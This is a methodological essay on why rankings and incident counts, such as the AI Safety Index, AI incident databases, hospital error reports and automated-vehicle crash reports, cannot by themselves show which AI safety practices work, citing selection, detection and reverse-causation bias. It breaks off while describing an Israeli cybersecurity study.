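# What observational comparisons of organisations can reveal about which AI safety practices work

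## What is being compared when organisations are ranked on AI safety?

A safety practice is something an organisation does to reduce harm. Common examples in AI are outside testing of a model before release, live monitoring of how people use it, and a whistleblowing channel for staff who think something has gone wrong. Developers, the companies that build AI models, have such practices, and so do deployers, the organisations that use AI systems (a hospital with a triage tool, for example, or a bank with a chatbot). Organisations choose different practices because most are still voluntary, and they also have different safety records.

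A regulator drafting a rule and a safety team with the budget for one new project will look at those differences to decide which of these practices everybody else should copy.

An answer rests on three claims that are easy to confuse. In the case of outside testing, they are that a particular company does it, that companies that do it have better safety records than companies that don't, and that the testing caused the better records. The regulator needs the last of these. Documents or an inspection can show whether a company runs the tests. Comparing records requires incident counts from many companies. The causal claim depends on how many incidents the companies with testing would have had without it, which nobody can observe.

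Published rankings of AI developers mostly compare which practices each developer has. Some surveys on "responsible AI" also attempt to compare safety records, using companies' own descriptions of their practices and incidents, but these surveys have other problems. Rankings can't yet show which developers to imitate, even though they look like lists for that purpose.

### The AI Safety Index

The main example here is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine developers, most of them included because their models are among the most capable. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a questionnaire that some of the companies answered. They sorted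 it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered the domains closest to their own field and gave every company a letter from A to F, using a written scale that defines each letter. The scale is absolute, so all nine companies could in principle get an A, or an F. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domain scores into an overall score.

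| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

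(OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the Institute's summary table and as a C+ in its text, so the letters deserve less attention than the numbers.)

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care most about a company's legal structure and another about its whistleblowing policy. The domains are weighted equally, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain evenly, the quality of a whistleblowing policy makes up one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and disclosure of the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) makes up one sixtieth. This difference comes from how the Institute grouped its indicators, not from how much harm each practice prevents, which nobody has measured.

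*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Anthropic scored highest while the industry as a whole was failing to combat "existential" threats. This accurately describes the grades, which are expert opinions on how close each company comes to what a responsible developer ought to do. The grading procedure does not test whether companies with higher grades cause less harm, or whether any of the 37 indicators reduces harm.

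The ranking is still useful, because the reviewers found much that a regulator would want to know, including some practices that exist on paper but seem not to work. They judged the whistleblowing record inconsistent with the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If the experts' standards are right, copying the top company is sensible advice. Many of those standards can be defended without statistics. For example, if a tester finds a dangerous flaw before release and the company fixes it, the testing has removed a danger. But the argument for copying then rests on what the experts already believed about testing, because the ranking doesn't test whether the standards it applies to companies are good ones.

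Even with perfect incident data, comparing these nine companies can't show whether a practice works if none of them uses it. The Future of Life Institute found that none of them runs human uplift trials on its flagship model. These are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. The comparison therefore can't show whether these trials are the most valuable practice on the list or a waste of money.

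Organisations also adopt practices in bundles. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so if it turned out to have the fewest incidents, the reason could be its safety framework, its whistleblowing policy, its published system prompts, or something the Institute didn't assess. An overall score like the index's is similar to what other industries call a maturity score, which measures how many safety practices an organisation has and how developed they are. Because such a score combines the practices into one number, it can't show which of them mattered.

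Some rankings compare AI models rather than the organisations that build them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, ranked worst. A company whose model does well on the tracker has presumably done something right, but identifying what it did requires a further study of how the companies differ.

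### Why the grades can't be checked against incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. The nine overall scores already take incidents into account, so checking whether companies with better grades have fewer incidents would reveal very little, even if the correlation came out in the expected direction, as it might well do.

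The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response" to the current harms domain. For each company, the Future of Life Institute lists publicly reported incidents and how the company responded. xAI's entry concerns its chatbot Grok, which by one estimate produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. OpenAI's entry includes lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and a fatal overdose. DeepSeek's incident seems more like a near miss: security researchers found an open database with over a million records, and the company locked it within about half an hour of being contacted.

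On the written scale for the current harms domain, an A requires "no meaningful safety failures" and an F means "widespread failures". A company with a bad record will therefore get a bad grade in this domain, which will lower its overall score, whatever its practices are and whether or not they work.

xAI got an F for current harms and Google DeepMind got a C, although xAI did at least as well on all four sets of safety benchmarks in that domain. On three of them, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same average scores (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57 out of 1). On the fourth, where lower is better, Grok scored 47.1 and Gemini 57.7. Part of the gap in grades may come from watermarking of AI-generated content, which Google does and for which the Institute found no evidence at xAI. But when the Institute explains xAI's failing grade, it points to the sexualised images. If the reviewers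 had given xAI a C as well, its overall score would have risen by as much as a third of a point, from 0.65 to about 0.98, enough to move it from seventh place to fifth.

Dropping the current harms domain and correlating incidents with the average of the other five would help, but probably not enough, because every panellist received the entire evidence file, including incidents, whichever domains they graded. The scale for risk assessment, nominally a domain about testing, also refers to outcomes, defining an F as "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A reviewer who has just read about a wrongful-death suit may well think worse of the same company's testing. It is impossible to tell whether any reviewer did, since the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. For a clean comparison, reviewers would have to grade the practices without seeing the incident record, and researchers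 would then count the incidents that happened afterwards.

The Institute had a good reason to include the incidents. It describes the new indicator as a "reality check" on what companies say about themselves, and anyone deciding which company to trust would want that check in the score. Including them becomes a problem only when someone uses the score to explain the incidents, which already count towards it.

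### What experts know about safety frameworks

Frontier AI safety frameworks have had more attention than most practices. In these documents, developers set out how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if the results are worrying. In a typical clause, the company commits to tightening security and restricting access before going further if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The AI Safety Index devotes a whole domain to these frameworks, and four of the nine companies it assesses, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, have none.

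The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the effectiveness of these frameworks "uncertain" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which draws on over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. Few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with their own frameworks, because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. For all the practices the report reviews, there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how far they reduce risk, or even how consistently companies carry them out.

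Companies don't seem to be filling the gap themselves. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. The update attributes the uncertainty to the lack of a common way to measure how mature a safeguard is or how it performs over time.

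"Uncertain" here means that the frameworks may prevent a great deal of harm or none. A B- for safety frameworks (Anthropic's grade, the best of the nine) therefore cannot be treated as evidence of fewer future incidents.

What it means to have a framework also changes quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach certain danger thresholds. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. A study that simply compared companies with and without a framework would treat a firm promise to pause as equivalent to a promise to consider pausing.

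### Splitting a difference into two parts

Suppose we had much better data than this, with an honest count of incidents at each of a hundred developers and a clear record of which ones use outside testing. The comparison would still be observational, because each company chose whether to use the testing. A basic obstacle would remain, and a little arithmetic shows what it is.

Say that companies with outside testing (the adopters) average 12 incidents a year and companies without it average 6. On its face, testing looks harmful, or at best useless. But suppose the adopters are the companies with the most users and the most powerful models, and that without testing they would have averaged 20. Then testing prevents 8 incidents a year at each of them. The general relation is:

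observed difference = effect on adopters + difference that would have existed anyway

To see why this always holds, write A₁ for the adopters' average with the practice, A₀ for what their average would have been without it, and N₀ for the non-adopters' average. Then

A₁ − N₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − N₀)

The right-hand side subtracts A₀ and adds it back, so the equation is true for any value of A₀. With the numbers above, 12 − 6 = (12 − 20) + (20 − 6), or +6 = −8 + 14. The effect is −8, and the remaining +14 is selection bias, the error that arises because the organisations compared differ, or entered the sample, in ways related to the outcome.

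The difficulty is that A₀ never happened. The researcher sees the 12 and the 6, and has to get the third number from somewhere else. Very different stories fit the same data:

| Adopters' average without testing (unobserved) | Effect on adopters | Difference that would have existed anyway | Observed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −8 | +14 | +6 |
| 12 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 9 | +3 | +3 | +6 |

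In the bottom row, testing makes things worse, perhaps because staff relax once an outsider has signed off. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows. Data from a thousand companies instead of a hundred would make the estimates of 12 and 6 more precise but provide no more information about A₀.

Selection bias can just as easily make a practice look better than it is. Suppose adopters average 6 incidents and other organisations average 12, but the adopters are well-run companies that would have averaged 6 without the practice. The raw gap is −6, the practice's effect is zero, and the whole gap is selection bias. I would argue that bias in this direction is more dangerous because it produces the result everyone hoped to see.

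The effect on adopters also doesn't fully answer the regulator's question, because the effect on other companies may differ. If testing prevents 8 incidents a year at companies that would have had 20, it can't prevent 8 at companies that only have 6. If it prevents the same 40 per cent of incidents at both, the other companies would each have 2.4 fewer a year. If it only catches the kinds of failure that very large developers have, it would prevent none at the others.

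### Where the bias comes from, and the designs that deal with it

Several things can produce the gap between A₀ and N₀. One is a confounder, which affects both whether an organisation adopts a practice and how many incidents it has. The number of users is an obvious candidate, because large companies can afford more testing and also have more exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as chat sessions, flights or hours worked. Dividing incidents by exposure gives an incident rate, which adjusts for the amount of activity but not for other confounders, such as competent management.

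Reverse causation means that the outcome brings about the practice, as when a company hires outside testers after a year with many safety incidents. Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because failed organisations are missing from the data. If careless start-ups close after their first scandal, the careless ones that remain will make carelessness look safer than it is. Detection bias distorts the incident count because organisations that look harder for incidents find more of them. A company with good monitoring can therefore record more incidents than its rival even if it has fewer.

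Researchers in medicine and economics have worked out several ways to estimate what would have happened without a practice. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns the practice by lottery, so that the two groups would have had the same average without it, apart from chance. Where nobody can run a lottery, a quasi-experiment uses a rule, a date or an accident of circumstance in place of random assignment. Three kinds are common:

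- Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in a group that adopted a practice and subtracts the change in a group that did not, on the assumption that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
- An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts adoption of a practice and affects the outcome only through that adoption, such as an insurance discount for outside testing that happens to be available in some places and not in others.
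- Regression discontinuity compares organisations just above and just below a threshold that triggers a rule, for instance a revenue limit above which the law requires an audit, and its answer applies only to organisations near that threshold.

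## Does a lower incident count mean a safer organisation?

Even random assignment can't correct for miscounted incidents. Suppose researchers gave live monitoring to fifty of a hundred deployers, chosen at random, and then counted the incidents at all hundred. The deployers with monitoring would detect more of their own incidents, so the researchers could easily conclude that monitoring causes harm. Quasi-experiments have the same weakness because they also rely on incident counts.

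### What goes into a recorded count

The number of incidents on record is a product of four things:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share detected × share reported

The share detected is the fraction of incidents that somebody notices and recognises for what they are. The share reported is the fraction of those that reach whoever keeps the record. Here are two invented companies, each with 10 million chat sessions a year:

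| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True incidents per million sessions | 5 | 10 |
| Incidents that happen | 50 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents detected | 40 | 30 |
| Share reported | 90% | 50% |
| Incidents recorded | 36 | 15 |

Company B is twice as dangerous as Company A, but it records fewer than half as many incidents. Dividing by exposure doesn't correct this, because both companies have the same exposure. The recorded rates are 3.6 per million sessions for Company A and 1.5 for Company B, so Company B still looks safer.

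Multiplying the last two shares gives the capture share, the fraction of all incidents that are recorded, which is 72 per cent at A and 15 per cent at B. A's capture share is 4.8 times B's and its true rate is half of B's, so its recorded count is 4.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 times as high. Recorded counts rank the two companies in the wrong order whenever the more dangerous one has the lower capture share and the capture shares differ by a larger factor than the true rates.

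The same arithmetic limits how much of a gap uneven recording can explain. If we knew that B records at least a fifth of its incidents, a company with the same true rate and perfect records could show at most five times as many, so a twentyfold gap would have to be partly real. But we would need evidence for that minimum share from somewhere other than the incident count.

Detection bias affects the third factor in the formula. Reporting bias affects the fourth, and arises because organisations report different fractions of the incidents they find. A law requiring companies to report every incident they know about would address reporting bias but not detection bias.

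### Hospitals that look harder find more

In the early 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found more medication errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork, the opposite of what she had expected. Her 1996 paper, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises, covers eight units from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. The better a unit's members rated their nurse manager's coaching, the more errors the investigators had found there, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings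 matched exactly).

The well-led units either made more mistakes or hid fewer, and Edmondson had several reasons to believe they hid fewer. A colleague who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking matched the ranking by error count except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial". Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of errors found only through voluntary reports. Its correlation with the number of errors that chart review also found was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight units. Adverse drug events that involved no human error, which staff had no reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership.

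This is decent evidence that willingness to report varies between units, though the sample was tiny. It doesn't show that the open units were safer. Edmondson thought it plausible that open, well-coordinated units make fewer errors, but said her data couldn't distinguish the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

A much larger study looked at detection directly. After major surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their veins, and hospitals find many of these clots with ultrasound and other scans. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 American hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into four groups by scanning rate. Recorded clots rose from 5.0 per thousand discharges in the group that scanned least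 (32 scans per thousand) to 13.5 in the group that scanned most (167 scans per thousand). The rate increased from each group to the next, even after adjustment for patients' risk.

Doctors also order scans because a patient's leg has swollen, so some of the extra scanning may be a response to extra clots. A second result from Bilimoria and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. They scored hospitals on signs of quality, such as accreditations, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The top hospitals gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5 per cent against 93.3) and still had more recorded clots (6.4 per thousand against 4.8). Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis with clinical records and a more detailed adjustment for risk. Scanning was still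 the dominant influence on clot rates, and no other hospital characteristic had a significant association with them. This makes it less likely that better hospitals record more clots simply because they attract sicker patients.

A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate would therefore tend to choose one that rarely looked for clots. Measures of this kind are still used. *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* describes a US government indicator for clots around the time of surgery. The indicator belongs to a set whose purposes include ranking surgical programmes and imposing financial penalties on hospitals.

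Staff at English hospitals send incident reports to a central national system, and the hospital regulator was using each hospital's reporting rate to help judge its safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) used 5.9 million of these reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. About 70 per cent described events that had harmed nobody. For 2011, the paper compared each trust's reports per hundred admissions with other measures of its quality. The reporting rate had a correlation of −0.01 with risk-adjusted mortality and 0.09 with patients' ratings of their care, and neither differed significantly from zero.

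The staff survey was more informative. The reporting rate had no significant correlation with whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (0.09). It was higher where staff said their trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but they are what you would expect if the reporting rate depends more on how comfortable people are with reporting than on how many incidents occur.

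Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators shouldn't use reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They also cite an earlier check of reports against patients' case notes, which found that the reporting system contained only about 5 per cent of the errors that had caused harm. A hospital starting from that rate would double its count of these errors if it persuaded staff to report one in ten, even if no more patients were harmed.

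The mortality index is only weakly associated with avoidable deaths, so Howell and colleagues may have missed a real link between reporting and safety. But their results don't support treating a high count as a good sign either, as Edmondson's units might suggest. They had expected hospitals with low mortality to report more incidents, but those hospitals did not.

### How an AI incident gets into a database

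Most research on AI incidents uses three public collections. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository curate individual cases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports about AI into events, including hazards that haven't harmed anybody.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three. They screened the OECD's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates, and treated a harmful episode and any later lawsuits over it as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, with 2,872 from the two curated databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. They then examined what the companies involved had told investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose important risks, and they can be liable for misleading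 statements. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

The companies had reported 33 of those 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in their securities filings. This figure excludes incidents they disclosed only on a blog or to another regulator, and one bad chatbot answer may be too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. But outsiders had already made these incidents public, so the companies weren't keeping them secret by leaving them out. A count of AI incidents based on what companies volunteer in their filings will therefore include very few.

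The databases therefore depend on journalists, litigants and regulators, and for most AI incidents the share of an organisation's incidents that they record depends largely on how much attention it attracts from these groups. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. OpenAI, which the matched sample excludes because it is private, has more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet. All of these companies also have very large numbers of users. Nobody can tell from the count alone how much of it comes from heavy use, dangerous products or reporters who cover the company full-time.

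Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be noticed than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which somebody must detect a harm, recognise it as an AI failure and create a lasting record of it, with biases multiplying across the stages. A shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral will probably be recorded, while a slow harm to people in a remote region, in a sector without a regulator, probably won't be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three collections, gives emotional dependency as an example of a harm that builds up without producing an event to report. A company whose product makes many people slightly worse off can therefore have fewer recorded incidents than one whose product fails once in public.

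Companies that disclose more of their failures look worse in incident counts, much as Edmondson's well-led units did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 records of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Sellers with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and its largest block of records comes from a single independent research site. The sources seldom cover safeguards that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records they contain no information on how the safeguards performed.

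Companies could fill many of these gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, while public databases have only what somebody published or volunteered. Sean McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, had hoped that companies would share this data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he says they mostly haven't and blames liability. A frank written account of a harm could help a plaintiff in court, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits awaiting the result. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to keep incidents private, and perhaps also to look for them less carefully. Laws that require companies to report incidents to the authorities are starting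 to change the incentive to keep them private.

### Counts of banned accounts

Developers publish some numbers of their own, such as how many accounts they have banned for misuse. These are even harder to interpret, because a ban is the company's own action, and the company can only ban the abusers it catches.

Suppose 100,000 accounts are misusing a model and the developer catches and bans 10 per cent of them, or 10,000. The next year it invests heavily in detection, which deters half of the abusers and catches 30 per cent of the remaining 50,000. It now bans 15,000 accounts. Abuse has halved, but the published number of bans has risen by half. A rival that bans nobody may have no abusers, or it may not be looking for them. User reports of abuse have a similar problem, since a more visible "report" button will bring in more of them.

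Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* when they tried to chart AI incidents relative to usage for the insurance industry. They list investment in detection as a source of bias in the enforcement counts from OpenAI and Anthropic, and note that the counts are also inconsistent over time. An insurer that charged higher premiums to companies with more bans would discourage them from detecting misuse.

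### Crash reports on automated vehicles

One part of the AI industry already has compulsory incident reporting. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while a vehicle is driving itself or helping its driver to steer and control its speed, or within 30 seconds afterwards. The rules are the same for every company in each category, and crashes are physical events, so you might expect recorded counts to be more useful for ranking organisations here than elsewhere.

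A company can only report crashes that it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some vehicles send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers have to wait for the owner to complain, and the owner may not mention that the driver assistance was on. A manufacturer may therefore report more crashes just because it has better data links. In NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on driver-assistance systems, 12 companies had reported 392 crashes, with Tesla, Honda and Subaru reporting the most. The most common sources were automatic data transmission and customers' complaints or claims. NHTSA released these figures with a warning that readers couldn't use them to compare manufacturers' safety.

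Another reason for the warning was that companies don't have to report their fleet size or mileage. In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2026), asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures, but NHTSA declined. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not as material for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, because a single crash can reveal a faulty sensor whatever the mileage. But anyone who ranks companies by these counts is using them for a purpose that NHTSA has repeatedly rejected.

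IIHS encountered another kind of detection bias when it used the reports to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers. It first excluded 25 per cent of the unique records it investigated, because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78 per cent of the remaining crashes to be less severe than those people typically report to the police, which left about 17 usable records in every hundred. Human drivers often don't call the police about a scratched bumper, whereas the operator of an automated vehicle may have to report one. A comparison of raw counts would therefore include nearly all the crashes of automated vehicles but only the more severe crashes of human drivers.

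IIHS counted only crashes serious enough that both sides would report them, which is a good solution wherever it's available. Serious incidents are harder to overlook, so the share detected is higher and probably more even across companies. The English hospitals provide weak evidence of this, since reports of deaths correlated slightly with mortality (0.16) while reports overall did not. But serious incidents are rare, so a company needs a great deal of exposure before their number means much. This method will also be harder to apply to chatbots, because there is no marker as clear as an airbag going off to show that a conversation made someone's depression worse.

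### What if the bias is constant?

If every company recorded the same share of its incidents, say 15 per cent, the ranking would be correct even though all the counts would be far too low.

There is little reason to expect different organisations to capture the same share of their incidents. Scanning rates differed fivefold between groups of hospitals, and crash data reach some carmakers almost at once and others late or never. Worse, the share captured depends on the safety practices we want to evaluate. A developer with live monitoring and a trusted whistleblowing channel will presumably capture a larger share than a developer with neither.

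Recorded incident rates are much more useful for tracking a single organisation over time. Suppose Company B consistently captures 15 per cent of its incidents while its true rate falls from 10 to 8 per million sessions. Its recorded rate falls from 1.5 to 1.2, which is the same 20 per cent drop, so B can calculate the percentage change from its own records without knowing what share of incidents it captures. It can't calculate how many incidents were prevented, because over 10 million sessions there were 20 fewer incidents but its records show only 3 fewer. A company can learn a lot from its own trend if it divides its incident counts by exposure and keeps its definitions, detection tools and treatment of people who report unchanged.

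The share of incidents that an organisation captures tends to change when its safety practices do. If a company introduces monitoring in March, its ability to find incidents also jumps in March, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect on safety with the effect on detection. Reporting can also grow for years. English acute hospitals submitted 66,931 incident reports from 2003 to 2005 combined, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to political emphasis on patient safety and staff's willingness to report, and the increase is not a plausible measure of growing danger on the wards.

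Reporting definitions also change. In 2022, a driver-assistance crash was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed away. Since June 2025, a tow-away alone no longer makes such a crash reportable, and minor crashes of fully automated vehicles have had to pass a $1,000 damage threshold unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A manufacturer's count could have dropped that summer with no change in its cars. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make trends hard to compare.

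A change in the mix of incidents can make a trend in incident counts misleading, even if an organisation detects each kind as well as before. Suppose a company records 80 per cent of sudden, obvious harms and 10 per cent of slow ones. In the first year it has 50 of each and records 40 + 5 = 45. In the second year it has 20 obvious harms and 100 slow ones, and records 16 + 10 = 26. Its true total has risen from 100 to 120, but its recorded total has fallen by more than 40 per cent. This seems a real risk for AI companies, which can most easily fix the failures that embarrass them in public.

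When a company improves its detection, it can keep its incident trend comparable over time by running the old method alongside the new one for a while and continuing the old series separately. It can also have reviewers check a random sample of sessions the same way every quarter, which gives an estimate of the true rate that doesn't depend on who complains. Neither is possible with press-based databases, because no company controls how much journalists cover it. Trout and colleagues list attention bias and growing under-reporting among the problems with the AI Incident Database.

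When detection has changed, a trend is still informative in one case, where detection has improved and the recorded rate has fallen anyway. Suppose Company B doubles its capture share from 15 to 30 per cent, and its recorded rate still falls from 1.5 to 1.2 per million. Its true rate has then fallen from 10 to 4 per million. Such a company has almost certainly become safer, and by more than its records show, provided that it is still counting the same kinds of incident.

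## Do safety practices prevent incidents, or do incidents prompt safety practices?

Even if every company found and recorded all of its incidents, comparing their practices and incidents could be misleading about which practices work, because companies often adopt a practice after something has gone wrong. Similarly, towns build flood walls after floods, so towns with walls tend to have a worse history of flooding.

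This is reverse causation, and it can hide a benefit completely. In an invented example, 1,000 companies are alike except that 200 of them use outside testing at the start of the year. Testing cuts a company's chance of a serious incident that year from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, so 20 of the 200 companies with testing have an incident, as do 160 of the 800 without it. Half of those 160 then take up testing. In December a researcher asks all 1,000 companies whether they use outside testing and whether they had an incident in the past year.

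| | Companies | Had an incident | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing in January | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| No testing in January | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Testing in December | 280 | 100 | 36% |
| No testing in December | 720 | 80 | 11% |

The researcher sees only the December rows, where companies with testing are more than three times as likely to have had an incident. The rows would look the same if no company had changed its practice all year and testing had more than tripled the risk. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher needs to know when each company started testing, which a one-off snapshot doesn't record.

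### What organisations buy after a ransomware attack

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly organisations react to an incident. It covered 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. (Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays.) The study matched each organisation to one in the same narrow industry with a similar number of employees and no reported attack. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation had in 2018 and 2022.

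A US government framework divides security into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Hajizada and colleagues counted how many of the five each organisation covered with at least one product.

| | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 | +0.88 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 | +0.42 |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.49 | +0.46 |

This is a difference-in-differences calculation that treats the attack as the cause, where a study of safety would normally treat the practice as the cause. Organisations that were not attacked added 0.42 functions, which is probably what the attacked organisations would have added anyway. Subtracting that from 0.88 leaves 0.46 as the effect of being attacked. The unrounded figures give an estimate of 0.471, with a standard error of 0.171 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.81. The reaction was even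 clearer for the four kinds of product that the researchers consider most important, such as firewalls. Attacked organisations went from an average of 1.31 of the four to 1.91, while the others fell from 1.41 to 1.37.

In 2022, organisations that had suffered an attack covered 25 per cent more functions than those that hadn't, but the two groups had been practically identical in 2018. A researcher with only the 2022 figures would miss this change and might conclude that security products are useless, or even that they attract attackers.

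The products could still prevent ransomware, even though the 2018 column shows that future victims had as many of them as everyone else. If organisations with valuable data attract more attacks and also buy more protection, the extra protection could offset the extra danger. Matching on industry and headcount only partly corrects for this.

The estimate of 0.46 assumes that both groups would have expanded equally without the attacks. With only one year of data from before the attacks, nobody can check whether the groups were already diverging. The database also had a new product classification by 2022. Hajizada and colleagues argue that this affected both groups alike, which is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the new system recorded more of the products that attacked organisations buy. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the comparison organisations may have had attacks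 that they didn't disclose and bought products in response.

Still, this is good evidence that incidents prompt security spending, and other research supports this. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 listed American companies for eight years, found that data breaches and investment in information technology influence each other. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, describe how simple correlations produce spurious results, in which organisations that spend more on security or install more updates seem to suffer more break-ins.

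### Recovering the effect of precautions in Israel

Incidents can prompt precautions, which makes it hard to tell whether precautions prevent incidents. The most ambitious attempt to find out is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023). It uses a survey that Israel's statistics bureau ran in 2020 and 2021. Firms had to answer by law, and 81 per cent of the 2,500 that received the survey did. It asked about twenty precautions and whether the firm had needed to handle any cyber attacks in the past 12 months. Gandal and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew about a set of government cybersecurity directives, and 46 per cent of those firms had handled an attack.

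An initial plain regression compared firms that were similar in size, industry type and internet use but took different numbers of precautions. Each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident. Firms with all six basic precautions (strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supports) were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have had an incident than comparable firms without the full set. Both results are statistically significant, but it is implausible that precautions such as strong passwords cause cyber attacks.

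To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directives. The government had issued these in June 2017, well before the period in which the survey counted incidents. A total of 384 firms said they had fully implemented them, and 609 said they had done so partly or not at all.

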